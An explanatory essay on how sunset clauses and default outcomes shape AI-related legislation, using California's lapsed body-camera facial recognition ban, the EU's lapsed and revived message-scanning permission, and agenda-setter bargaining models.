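# What happens when AI rules lapse, and why the default outcome matters

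## What lapses, and what holds afterwards

Laws on artificial intelligence often have time limits or delayed start dates. Some end on a fixed day, some begin to apply a year or more after their adoption, and some apply only until legislators agree on permanent rules. The default outcome, which political scientists also call the reversion point, is the legal position that holds if the date arrives and legislators have adopted nothing new. It may allow a use of AI or forbid it, and the expiry of two laws, one in 2023 and one in 2026, had opposite effects.

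The first was a Californian ban on police use of facial recognition and other biometric surveillance on officers' body cameras or the footage from them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019) kept the ban in effect "only until January 1, 2023", and it ended that day because the legislature had not renewed it. A few months later, a committee considered a bill to bring it back. The staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023), lists fourteen items of existing law, none of which restricts facial recognition on body cameras. State law therefore allowed police to use it once the ban lapsed.

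The second was a European permission to scan private messages for child sexual abuse. Some messaging and webmail companies do this by matching images against digital fingerprints of known material, and they may use classifiers and other AI to analyse text and traffic data. EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of those messages, so from 2021 the companies relied on a temporary exception. It expired after 3 April 2026 because the legislators could not agree on an extension, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which later restored it. The confidentiality rule then applied again in full, and scanning was unlawful unless a member state's own legislation provided for it.

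Expiry therefore doesn't consistently favour one political side, because it allows conduct that a rule had restricted and forbids conduct that a rule had permitted. Privacy campaigners had reason to dread the end of California's ban and to welcome the end of Europe's scanning permission. More than 50 civil rights and social justice organisations backed the bill to restore the ban, while European privacy groups fought against reinstating the permission.

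The default outcome is also only a legal position, and companies may not act in line with it. According to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced on 4 April that they would go on scanning. In California, the end of the ban allowed facial recognition in police body cameras but did not by itself bring it into use. The findings in the 2023 bill record that Axon, the most prominent maker of the cameras, had rejected the technology for them.

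### The forms a default outcome takes

California's default was no rule at all, while Europe's was the return of an earlier rule. Until December 2020, the EU's general data protection law alone governed this kind of scanning, and companies did it without any special exception. Then a change in the definition of "electronic communications service" brought messaging apps and webmail under the stricter confidentiality rules of the ePrivacy Directive, and the EU responded with a temporary exception in 2021. When the exception expired, companies fell under the directive as it then stood, rather than returning to their position before December 2020. After a lapse, the standing law of that day applies, and it may be much stricter or looser than the situation people remember from before the temporary measure.

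Most legislation has a third kind of default, which is to continue automatically. *After the sunset* distinguishes permanent from temporary laws by their default rules of termination. A permanent law stays in force until enough legislators vote to end it, while a temporary law expires on a set date.

The default can also be that a rule legislators have already adopted takes effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that companies must comply with Colorado's current AI law from 1 January 2027. If the state's legislators do nothing further, that requirement will take effect, and opponents of the law would need a new vote to change that. Ranchordás (2015), in *Innovation experimentalism in the age of the sharing economy*, calls such delayed starts "sunrise clauses" and recommends them for technologies that may prove risky, because innovators can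 see the coming constraints and adjust to them.

Finally, the default may be that someone else decides. An agency may write the rule that the legislature did not, a president may issue an order, or a court may have to settle what the remaining law means. Power may also pass to another level of government, and this can happen alongside the return of an old rule. When the European permission lapsed, the old rule returned, but the ePrivacy Directive still let each of the 27 member states legislate its own exception for the investigation of crime.

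### Lapse, repeal, deferral, non-enforcement and review

A rule lapses when its time runs out and it loses force without a new vote to repeal it. A statute may still describe this as a repeal. Under California's act, the section "is repealed" on its final date, but the only vote behind that repeal took place in 2019, when the legislature adopted the ban and its end date together. An ordinary repeal requires a new decision, as in Colorado, where a new act repealed and replaced the state's first AI Act on 14 May 2026.

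A deferral is a change in law that postpones the date from which an adopted rule applies. The rule's text may stay the same, but the people it would have protected or burdened wait longer. In practice, a deferral can overlap with a repeal. Colorado's replacement act, for example, changed the substance of the law and also postponed the compliance date.

Under non-enforcement, the law stays in force but the authorities choose not to apply it. This gives a company less security than the end of its legal duty would, because the authorities may change their minds and, in some systems, private parties can still sue. California's ban, for example, let anyone ask a court for an order against an agency that broke it, so a police chief's promise not to enforce the ban could not have ruled out lawsuits.

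A review clause requires a public body to examine how a law is working. Unlike a sunset clause, it does not end the law, which stays in force if the review leads to no change. In the EU this body is usually the European Commission, which proposes legislation, but the Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, decide whether to change the law. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) examined 133 reviews from 2013 to 2016 and found that Parliament and Council seldom reacted to them directly.

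The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has many review clauses, all in Article 112. One of them requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary", for instance in the light of new technology. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, reads this as leaving the Commission free not to act, which he considers a serious defect. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) instructs officials not to include a commitment to a new proposal in the review clauses they draft, because the treaties leave it to the Commission whether and when to make one. The same guidance notes that legislators use review clauses for matters on which they could not agree, often with deadlines too short for a serious evaluation. Neither side loses anything if those matters are never reopened.

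### Five instruments

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it; the last line of California's ban is one. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, observed that such statutes make up a significant part of the US Congress's business. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) distinguish clauses that end a law automatically from those that make its expiry depend on a positive or negative vote of the legislature. The type of vote matters a great deal when the legislature doesn't act, because a law that needs a vote in favour to survive then expires, while a law that lasts until it is voted down stays in force.

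An interim derogation, such as the European scanning permission, is a temporary exception to a standing rule, meant to last until legislators agree on a permanent law. The Commission proposed the permanent law on scanning in May 2022, and negotiators had still not agreed on it four years later.

An emergency power is an authority that the executive may use after declaring an exceptional situation. In the United States, for example, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. These powers matter to the study of lapses chiefly because they may allow an executive to continue a policy after the statute that authorized it has expired.

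A savings clause keeps orders, permits or duties in force after the law behind them has lapsed. If a court approves a one-year order in March under a surveillance statute that expires in April, a savings clause lets the order run until the following March. The European regulation of 2026 has a provision that looks similar, but it eased companies into the new law and did not cover the months when they had no law to rely on. It gave eight months' grace to companies that were already using a scanning technology without having completed the required consultation with their data protection authority, provided that they began the consultation within a month and cooperated.

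Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, can also have an end date. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft that would set aside state laws on AI development for three years. Once such a provision lapsed, states could regulate AI development again, and developers would lose their protection from state rules.

### Who must act, and by what majority

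To predict how a deadline will end, it helps to know who has to act to avoid the default and how large a majority they need. Renewing a federal statute in the United States takes a vote in the House, a vote in the Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60 of 100 senators, and the president's signature, unless two thirds of both houses override a veto. Each of these is a veto player, a person or body whose consent is needed to change the law, and one refusal is enough to let the statute lapse. If Congress had passed the same statute without an end date, the same requirements would make it hard to repeal. High hurdles protect whichever outcome is the default, and an expiry date changes that default from keeping the law to losing it.

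In 2026 the European Parliament voted on the scanning permission under two different rules within four months, which makes the effect of the default easy to see. On 26 March it voted on whether to extend the permission before it expired, with a simple majority of the votes cast deciding the matter. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) gives the result as 228 in favour, 311 against and 92 abstentions. The default was expiry, so the permission lapsed.

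The Council then adopted a text to restore the permission and sent it to Parliament for a second reading, where the default is reversed. Under Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, the law counts as adopted in the Council's wording if Parliament takes no decision within three months. Rejecting that wording takes a majority of all members, including those absent, which in July 2026 meant 360 votes. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026), 314 members voted on 9 July to reject the text, 276 voted against rejection and 17 abstained. The motion to reject therefore failed by 46 votes, although more members supported it than opposed it.

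The opponents of scanning prevailed in March with 311 votes and failed in July with 314. Another 112 members did not vote in July, according to EDRi's *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026), which had the same effect as voting for the Council's text. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that campaigned against the permission, says the permission's supporters chose the last sitting before the summer break because many members would be away. Its description of the counting rule agrees with the treaty. The two votes were not on identical texts, and in July the opponents won enough support for an amendment excluding end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council accepted the amendment, and the new permission runs from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028.

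### Why AI rules carry so many dates

One reason is that the technology changes quickly. The 2023 California bill would at first have banned facial recognition on body cameras for ten years, but the committee cut this to three, reasoning that technology often improves very quickly. The committee cited a 2020 Purdue University dissertation in which matching errors reached 100% when the wearer was moving, and whose author expected that better cameras and software might close the gap. If they did, part of the case for the ban would no longer hold.

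Speed does not settle the date, though, because a date late enough for good evidence may well be too late to keep up with the technology. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a proper evaluation needs three to four years of data on a law in application, whereas Schrepel writes that AI capabilities can change within weeks.

Delays in writing technical standards also create pressure to move the dates on which the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin. The Act states many of these requirements in general terms, and companies look to standards for the detail of what they must build, test and document. The European standards bodies have taken longer over this work than the Commission first planned.

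The last reason is disagreement. Legislators who cannot settle a question permanently can often settle it for two or three years, and each side can tell its supporters that the matter is still open. The European permission was extended once, lapsed and was then revived, all while legislators were still negotiating the permanent law. The terms each side will accept depend heavily on what it expects to happen without a deal, and a simple bargaining model makes that dependence exact.

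## How the default outcome shapes a legislative deal

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed that when voters can only accept or reject a proposed budget, a worse fallback lets the drafter win a bigger budget. In many American localities, a school board or a public works department drafted a single budget, and residents voted yes or no. If they voted no, the law supplied a fallback, such as last year's budget or no money at all. Economists often assume that majority voting delivers what the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, wants, because any other proposal would lose to it. Romer and Rosenthal objected that somebody first has to put the median voter's preferred proposal to a vote, and often nobody can.

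### One proposer and one voter

Their model applies easily to the strictness of an AI rule. Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no restriction) to 100 (a complete ban). Each person has a favourite point on this scale and likes a rule less the further it lies from that point. The proposer decides which text goes to the vote. The pivotal voter is the person whose vote decides whether the text passes. Under simple majority, this is the median voter.

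Write the voter's favourite point as m, the proposal as x and the default outcome as q. The voter accepts the proposal if

|x − m| ≤ |q − m|

or in words, if the proposal is at least as close to the voter's favourite as the default is. The proposer works out which proposals would pass this test and picks the one closest to their own favourite.

Suppose the voter's favourite outcome is 40 and the proposer's is 80. If the default is 0, meaning no rule, the voter ends up 40 points from their favourite when the vote fails, so they will accept anything up to 80. The proposer asks for 80 and gets it, which leaves the voter as badly off as with no rule. If the default is 20, the voter ends up only 20 points from their favourite when the vote fails, so they will accept nothing above 60.

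| Default | What the voter accepts | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 80 | 80 |
| 20 | 20 to 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | 50 |
| 40 | only 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 20 to 60 | 60 |
| 90 | 0 to 90 | 80 |

For any default from 0 to 40, the final rule is 80 minus the default, so lowering the default by one point makes the rule one point stricter. A default between 40 and 80 stays in place because the proposer wants a stricter rule and the voter wants a looser one. If the default is above 80, both want a looser rule, and the proposer loosens it only to 80.

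In Romer and Rosenthal's own model, the proposer is a bureau that wants the largest budget it can get, although they found that the results change very little if the proposer has a favourite point instead. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for the new one, because a No vote leaves them with the old one. Under a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best new bridge would be the same whatever the state of the old one, provided a new one was worth building at all.

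Voters can therefore be better off when the authority can impose some tax without a vote, a result that Romer and Rosenthal called "seemingly perverse". In the example above, if the proposer could impose a rule of 20 without a vote, the final rule would be 60 instead of 80, which is 20 points closer to what the voter wants.

The same reasoning made them wary of sunset laws. The US Congress was then considering a bill requiring federal programmes to be reauthorized at least every five years, and its supporters hoped it would end outdated ones. Romer and Rosenthal replied that there are many programmes a majority would never allow to end. For those, a default of zero funding may strengthen the agency that writes the budget request, especially if the committees are too busy to examine the request properly.

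### Two veto players and an expiry date

Most legislation needs the consent of more than one person or chamber. Suppose there are two veto players and a permanent rule set at 50, on a scale where higher numbers are stricter. One player prefers 30 and the other prefers 70. The first will veto any stricter rule and the second any looser one, because those changes would move the rule further from what they prefer. The rule therefore stays at 50, as would any permanent rule between 30 and 70.

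If the rule instead has an expiry date, strictness falls to 0 when it lapses. The player at 30 would then be 30 points from their preferred level, so they will accept any renewal up to 60. The player at 70 would be 70 points away and will accept any rule on the scale. The player at 70 would therefore draft a renewal at 60, while the player at 30 would draft one at 30. Both players would rather keep the rule at 50 than lose it, so an unchanged renewal is also possible, but a drafter with sole control of the text has no reason to offer one.

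The more the other player dislikes the lapse, the stricter the renewal the drafter can get. When the player at 70 drafts, the strictest renewal they can get is twice the other player's favourite point, up to a limit of 70. If the other player's favourite is 25, the rule returns at 50, where it started. If it is 10, the rule returns at 20. If it is 0, that player prefers the lapse to any renewal, and the rule is not renewed. A permanent rule at 50 would have stayed in force against the same opponent, because the player at 70 would have blocked its repeal.

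An expiry date therefore breaks the deadlock. It favors the drafter if the reluctant player fears the lapse, and otherwise it favors an opponent, who only has to wait. In the body-camera case, Californian police who wanted to use facial recognition were in the opponent's position, because the ban expired without them having to win a vote.

When a permission expires, the example reverses, and the side that wants looser rules is the one that fears the lapse. Suppose an exemption from a ban sets strictness at 50, and the full ban, at 100, returns when the exemption lapses. The player at 70 will accept any rule at 40 or above, and the player at 30 will accept any rule on the scale. The renewed exemption ends up at 40 if the player at 30 drafts it and at 70 if the player at 70 does.

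A rule can also expire to something other than zero, which changes the drafter's advantage. If strictness fell to 20 instead of 0, the player at 30 would accept nothing above 40, so the renewal would land at 40 or 30 depending on the drafter, compared with 60 or 30 before. The drafter has less to threaten with when the default is less drastic. Here, the milder default also favours the side that wants a looser rule, since both possible results are below the old 50. Legislators sometimes choose a drastic default on purpose to force a decision, and one drawback is the advantage this gives the drafter.

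### School budgets in Oregon and New York

The main field evidence comes from Oregon, where voters decided school budgets by referendum. A district could raise taxes up to a set limit without voter approval. State law based that limit on the district's 1916 spending, plus 6% a year. Districts that had spent a lot in 1916 therefore had a comfortable default more than half a century later, while many others had a default of zero. This makes Oregon a good test of the model, because school officials in the 1970s could not have influenced spending in 1916.

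Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon school districts that held budget elections in 1971. They allowed for differences in family income, the cost of school spending to the taxpayer and the number of pupils per family. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open, while the average proposed budget was $957. Districts whose default was just below that threshold proposed 14.3% more spending than districts just above it. Given the standard error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 25%.

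The voters also seem to have misjudged the default. The state paid districts an average of $229 per pupil, which they would have received even if the vote failed. The estimates suggest that voters overlooked about 97% of this money. Had voters counted it, nearly all the districts would have been above the $211 threshold, which the average grant alone exceeded. Many voters thus appear to have approved large budgets to avoid a closure that the state grant would have prevented. This suggests that when a law is about to lapse, a drafter gains if people believe the default is terrible, even if the law that remains would be tolerable.

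Other parts of the data fit the model less well. A proposer who knew the voters' preferences would always win, and by the narrowest margin, yet 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. Among districts above the threshold, those with a default 10% higher proposed about 1.8% more spending, although the basic model predicts less. Ladha and colleagues attribute the failures to uncertainty about turnout and preferences. That is plausible, but a model with such uncertainty makes no firm prediction about the effect of the default above the threshold, so the evidence for the model comes mostly from the jump at the threshold.

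Another problem is that districts that spent heavily in 1916 may have differed from the others in ways that income and family size don't capture. A 1987 change in Oregon law helps with this. Under the new "safety net", a district that lost its vote could still spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) studied the change in *The twilight of the setter?* and found that it sharply limited the proposers' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. Other things may have changed in Oregon at the same time, but the model does predict that a milder default weakens the threat.

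New York had a milder default from the start. If voters rejected the budget in a school district outside the cities, the district could adopt a "contingency" budget, which kept the schools running but might require cutting activities such as interschool sports. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) examined 544 of these districts in the 1975–76 school year. Voters in 142 of them rejected the first budget, and 60 districts ended up with the contingency budget. Those 60 did not spend noticeably less than the rest. This result is consistent with the idea that a proposer has little to threaten voters with when the default is tolerable. It can't confirm that idea, because the researchers could not measure what the default would have been in districts that passed a budget.

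The New York results also show that not every proposer asks for as much as voters would approve. The average Yes vote was 63%, well above the bare majority that a budget-maximizing proposer would aim for. Budgets in small districts usually passed by wide margins, while the Yes vote in larger ones averaged close to 50%. Romer and colleagues read the close votes as a sign that officials in large districts were more ambitious, but they estimate that most of the effect of size comes from voters there having more varied opinions. A superintendent in a small town may ask for what most parents want.

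Most of this work is by Romer and Rosenthal themselves, with various co-authors. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996), an independent study of Oregon referendums from 1981 to 1986, reached a similar conclusion for large districts, which used low defaults and implicit threats of closure to get more spending than the median voter wanted. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that voters will approve more when the default is bad. The evidence is weaker for legislatures, because legislators can amend a bill, draft a rival one or trade votes, which Oregon's voters could not do.

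### When today's law is the next default

Romer and Rosenthal studied a single vote. But when a law is permanent, whatever passes today becomes the default the next time anyone tries to change it. Legislators who look ahead will care about how a law affects future bargaining as well as what it does.

In a second example, the voter is still at 40, but the proposers alternate, one at 80 and the other at 0. If a permanent law starts at 60, the proposer at 0 can bring it down to 20 and the next proposer can bring it back to 60, so the voter is always 20 points from their favourite. If the law instead expired to 0 before every vote, the proposer at 80 would get 80 and the proposer at 0 would leave it at 0, so the voter would always be 40 points away. A permanent law therefore protects this voter. It also gives them a reason to hold out for something close to 40, because neither proposer can move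 the law once it is at 40.

According to Dziuda and Loeper's *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2011), David Baron began the formal study of continuing laws in 1996. In Baron's model, legislators with fixed preferences decide the same question repeatedly under different proposers, and the law moves over time towards the median legislator's favourite. In Tasos Kalandrakis's 2004 model, three legislators divide a sum of money in every period, with the last division as the default, and eventually the proposer takes the whole sum each time. A continuing law can therefore restrain proposers on a question such as how strict a rule should be, but may not when legislators are dividing benefits among themselves.

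Permanence can also insure a party against losing power. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models two parties that split a fixed budget each year between a public good and payments to their own side. It compares spending that stops unless the parties renew it with spending that continues until they change it. Continuing programmes led to more spending on the public good. They were also better for both parties, judged before anyone knew who would be in power, if the parties were patient, power changed hands often and their views were not too far apart. If publicly funded testing of AI systems benefits everyone in a similar way, this is an argument for making the funding permanent, though a weaker one where the parties' views are far apart.

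These two parties always face the same problem, whereas Dziuda and Loeper let circumstances change. In their model, two players choose between two policies in every period, and events such as a recession or a security threat shift what both of them want. The policy changes only if both agree. A player who accepts a new policy because it suits current conditions may be unable to reverse it later, since the other player can refuse. Each player therefore sometimes votes against the policy they currently prefer, in favor of the one they would want if the two later disagreed.

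This caution reinforces itself, because the more often the players expect to disagree, the more it matters which policy is in place. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's numerical examples, the players' actual preferences conflict about 34% of the time, but they vote for opposite policies about 77% of the time. In the 2016 published version of their paper, Dziuda and Loeper showed that players with almost identical preferences can end up in complete gridlock if they are patient enough.

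An automatic expiry removes the reason for this caution. If the law always returns to the same default, today's agreement no longer determines where the next negotiation starts, and each player can vote on its current merits. Dziuda and Loeper proved that if the default can vary with circumstances, one set in advance can always give the two players at least as much combined welfare as continuing laws. A single default for all circumstances can do better or worse than continuing laws, although any advantage of continuing laws was small in the cases they computed. They concluded that their analysis supports sunset clauses.

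The argument applies most directly where every law in a field must have a sunset clause. Many American states have had such a requirement for their agencies. But most AI rules with an end date have one because negotiators agreed to it, and they could leave it out next time. A legislator who agrees to a three-year rule may reasonably worry that the renewal will have no end date, which brings back some of the caution that expiry was meant to remove.

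The same logic counts against making a rule easy to adopt and hard to remove. Dziuda and Loeper gave an example with three voters, in which adopting a policy takes two votes and repealing it takes all three. Because the voters look ahead and see that the policy would be very hard to remove, they almost never adopt it, and it is in force 0.04% of the time. If they ignored the future, it would be in force 45% of the time, compared with 31% under simple majority. Supporters of strict AI rules may therefore make them harder to pass by trying to make them hard to repeal.

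Dziuda and Loeper's support for sunset clauses and Romer and Rosenthal's warning about them come from models that leave out different things, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Dziuda and Loeper allow only two policies, partly to set aside the question of who makes the proposals. No extreme text exists in their model, so no player can use a terrible default to get one passed. Romer and Rosenthal's model has a proposer who can do that, but voting happens only once, so nobody has to worry about being stuck with the result. Both effects can occur with a real temporary law.

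*Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) finds that when the value parties place on a public good changes over time, a system of purely temporary or purely permanent spending is usually inefficient. Adding some flexibility to permanent programmes can make the result efficient, for example through sunset provisions or terms that adjust to circumstances. An AI rule could stay permanently in force while its threshold for covering a model changed with a published measure of computing power. That would reduce the need for an expiry date, although legislators would have to agree on the measure in advance.

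An end date is most useful when circumstances change a lot and both sides could tolerate the default for a while. It is most dangerous when one side controls the text and the other cannot accept a lapse.

### Where the assumptions fail

The basic model assumes that the proposer knows what the voter will accept. Suppose instead that the default is 20 and the proposer, at 80, is unsure whether the voter's favourite is 40 or 30. A voter at 40 would accept up to 60, but a voter at 30 only up to 40. The proposer can ask for 40 and be sure of getting it, or ask for 60 and risk ending up with 20. If the proposer wants to be as close to 80 as possible on average, it should ask for 60 whenever the chance that the voter is at 40 exceeds one half.

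A sensible proposer may thus cause a lapse almost half the time, even though both the proposer and the voter at 30 would have preferred a rule at 35 to a lapse. So a law can lapse even if no one with a veto wanted it to.

Uncertainty also weakens the case that a harsh default always favours the proposer. If the default in this example were 0, either voter would accept 60, but only the voter at 40 would accept 80. Asking for 80 would be worthwhile only if the chance of facing that voter were above three quarters. The harsher default would let the proposer win more, but the proposer would also lose more if the vote failed, which is a reason for caution.

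Treating policy as a single line is another simplification. An AI bill has to settle which systems it covers, what their developers must do, who enforces it and when it starts, and legislators who agree on one of these may disagree on the rest. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who can make several proposals in a row, with whatever passed last as the new default. When there are many ways to trade one group's interests against another's, the proposer gets their favourite outcome whatever the original default was. A default close to what the voter wants protects the voter on a line, but not here, because the proposer can keep assembling a new majority to take a little more from whoever is left out. A president or a second chamber with a veto can still stop the sequence, so the result matters less for US federal law than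 for decisions that a single majority can make.

Romer and Rosenthal also assumed that each vote stands alone. Legislators often attach one measure to another, which can change the result considerably. In the earlier example, the veto players are at 30 and 70, and the rule will expire to 0. If the player at 70 can add something to the bill that is worth ten points to the player at 30, the renewal can go up from 60 to 70. The effect is the same if the player at 30 would lose ten points should the bill fail, for instance because the bill also funds something that player needs.

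Bundling can also save a rule that an opponent would otherwise block. A player who prefers having no rule would accept one set at 50 in exchange for something worth at least 50 points to them. The relevant default in such a vote is everything that will happen if the whole package fails, and the lapse of the AI rule may be a small part of that.

The last simplification is that failing to agree does no harm beyond the default itself. In some Oregon districts, a failed vote closed the schools for several months. A voter who would suffer from this kind of disruption will accept an even worse deal. Harm to the drafter makes no difference in the basic model, because the voter accepts the first offer and the lapse never happens. It begins to matter when the voter can refuse and wait for a better offer.

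Oregon's voters could do this, since state law allowed several elections for the same budget, up to eight in some years. It gained them very little. In the 42 districts that lost the first vote, the average proposal fell only from $985 to $973 per pupil, and 19 of them offered the same budget or a slightly larger one. Most of them then passed it on the second attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that the prospect of closed schools brought out more supporters and changed some minds. They cite a Michigan district that rejected a budget, then approved an identical one after more women with school-age children turned out to vote. An approaching deadline can therefore change who votes and how, which the basic model treats as fixed.

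A drafter in a legislature usually has less control over the outcome than an Oregon school board does, because other members can propose their own text. They could, for example, propose a short extension of the old terms. In the example with veto players at 30 and 70, both would prefer another few months at 50 to a lapse, and both could still seek a better deal later.

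## The EU's temporary permission to scan private messages

In March 2026 the European Parliament and the Council each supported some extension of the EU's temporary permission to scan private messages for child sexual abuse, but the permission still expired.

### What the permission allowed

The permission, Regulation (EU) 2021/1232, suspended two provisions of the ePrivacy Directive for services such as messaging apps and webmail. Article 5(1) protects the confidentiality of communications, and Article 6(1) protects traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when. Companies could choose whether to scan.

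Companies could look for known images of abuse, unknown images of abuse, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. They find known images by hashing, which compares each picture's digital fingerprint with those of images that a child-protection organisation has already verified, according to the preamble to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). An unknown image has no fingerprint on file, so companies need a classifier, an AI system that estimates whether a picture shows abuse. To find grooming, they use software that looks for suspicious patterns in the text of conversations and for risk factors such as a large age difference.

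A hash match points to an image that someone has already checked, but a classifier only gives an estimate. The final text of the 2026 version (Council of the EU, 2026) requires a person to confirm a suspected new image or case of grooming before the company reports it. Companies must also publish their error rates and delete the data within 12 months of detecting the suspected abuse.

The permission removed only one legal obstacle. A company that scans messages also needs a legal ground under the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, which the permission does not supply, according to its preamble. EDRi's *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) argues that it is unclear what ground could cover scanning everybody's messages, and says that the German government therefore advised German providers not to scan. So even while the permission was in force,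 companies had less legal certainty than its supporters often suggested.

Besides the wait for a permanent law, there was a constitutional reason to keep the permission temporary. The preamble accepts that voluntary scanning interferes with all users' privacy, and that permanent, indiscriminate monitoring of communications interferes with the right to confidentiality. A short exception is easier to defend in court than an indefinite one, although each renewal weakens that defence.

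### The permanent law that did not arrive

The European Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022, ten months after the temporary one. Its draft would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Critics called this mass surveillance, and EU governments could not agree on it for more than three years. Parliament settled its position in November 2023, accepting scanning orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval.

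The original permission was due to end in 2024. That February, negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed to extend it until 3 April 2026, according to Agence Europe. The extension became law that spring.

The governments finally reached a common position in November 2025. They dropped mandatory scanning and proposed to make voluntary scanning permanent (Freshfields, *An Uncertain Path Forward*, 2026). The Commission would have to assess within three years whether detection duties were necessary and feasible. Negotiations with Parliament on the permanent law began in December, when the temporary permission had about four months left.

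This made another extension much harder to agree on than the one in 2024. The Council now wanted to make the temporary permission permanent, while Parliament wanted targeted searches. Any limit the Council accepted in an extension would have strengthened Parliament's case for the same limit in the permanent law, and an unchanged extension would have strengthened the Council's case for making the existing permission permanent.

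### How the permission expired

On 19 December 2025 the Commission proposed to extend the permission by two years, to 3 April 2028, which left legislators fifteen weeks before it was due to expire. EDRi, which campaigned against the scanning, writes that EU laws usually take at least a year to pass and presumes that the Commission chose the late date to rule out major amendments. EDRi offers no direct evidence of this, but the late date did favour those who wanted the text unchanged. The member states' ambassadors approved the proposal on 28 January without substantial amendment, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States approve extension of derogation from ePrivacy directive*.

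On 11 March, Parliament voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for a shorter and narrower extension. According to the European Parliament, members wanted the permission to end on 3 August 2027 and to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. Under this version, companies could search only for known images and for material that a user or an organisation had flagged, and only in the messages of people or specific groups whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a connection to such material. Birgit Sippel, the Social Democrat who led the negotiations for Parliament, said that a framework limited in this way would "withstand judicial scrutiny".

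The talks with the Council failed on 16 March, after two meetings. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports that the governments had authorised their negotiator, the Cypriot presidency, to be flexible about how long the permission would last but not about what it covered. Parliament mainly wanted limits on coverage, so a shorter extension of the old terms did not address its main demand.

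Ten days later Parliament voted again. Its officials had already scheduled a final vote because they expected a deal to approve. EDRi recounts that the conservative European People's Party (EPP) used the scheduled vote to propose an amendment matching Parliament's text to the Council's, which would have made the extension law at once. The night before, four European Commissioners wrote to all the members urging them to accept the Council's text. Sippel and others proposed Parliament's earlier limits again. In the final vote, members rejected the extension, and the permission expired a week later.

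The result is surprising because the Council wanted scanning to continue, so in the bargaining model it should have preferred a narrow permission to none. The presidency's explanation was that the large majority of governments thought Parliament's limits would make the measure ineffective, which would leave it hardly better than a lapse. The governments also had to consider the permanent law. EDRi cites leaked documents suggesting that the Council may have planned to have no deal rather than compromise.

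Whatever the Council's reasons, refusing benefited it. It could still get a broader permission, although EDRi writes that almost everyone thought the proposal was politically dead.

### How the Council brought it back

Parliament's rejection ended only the first reading. EDRi says that Roberta Metsola, Parliament's president and an EPP member, suggested that the governments force a second reading, a rarely used step. The Council adopted its position on 2 July. The EPP then obtained an urgent procedure that bypassed the civil liberties committee, and Parliament voted a week later.

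As in any second reading, the Council's text stood unless 360 members, an absolute majority, voted to reject or amend it. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records 314 votes to reject it on 9 July. Opponents had won with 311 votes in March, when the supporters of scanning were the ones who needed a majority.

The 360-vote threshold also decided much of what the new permission contains. Members voted on amendments that would have brought back most of the limits Parliament had wanted in March. EDRi's counts show that three of them won more votes than they lost and still failed:

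| Amendment | For | Against | Votes short of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan only specific suspects | 322 | 255 | 38 |
| No scanning for unknown images | 345 | 237 | 15 |
| No scanning for grooming | 346 | 254 | 14 |

All three amendments would have passed if they had needed only a majority of the votes cast, and companies would have received a permission much like the one the Council had refused in March. These figures come from an opponent of scanning, but Parliament's own account confirms the threshold the amendments had to meet.

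Two amendments on encryption did reach 360 votes. They exclude any message to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Without the words "will be", a company could check a message on the user's own phone before encrypting it, a method called client-side scanning. The Council's version had said only that the regulation should not be read as prohibiting or weakening encryption.

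Parliament then voted on whether to reject the amended text, which excluded encrypted messages from scanning. This time 276 members voted to reject it, 286 voted against rejection and 30 abstained. EDRi writes that the proposal would have failed under the usual majority rule. That is true of the first vote, but in this one rejection lacked even a simple majority. A fair number of members seem to have objected more to scanning encrypted messages than to scanning itself.

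The amended text then went back to the Council, which had three months to accept it. If the Council had refused any of the amendments, the two institutions would have had to enter conciliation, a further round of negotiation, and scanning would have remained unlawful in the meantime. Holding out would now have prolonged the lapse, and the Council accepted within two weeks. According to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, the Council noted that its acceptance did not settle its position on the permanent law.

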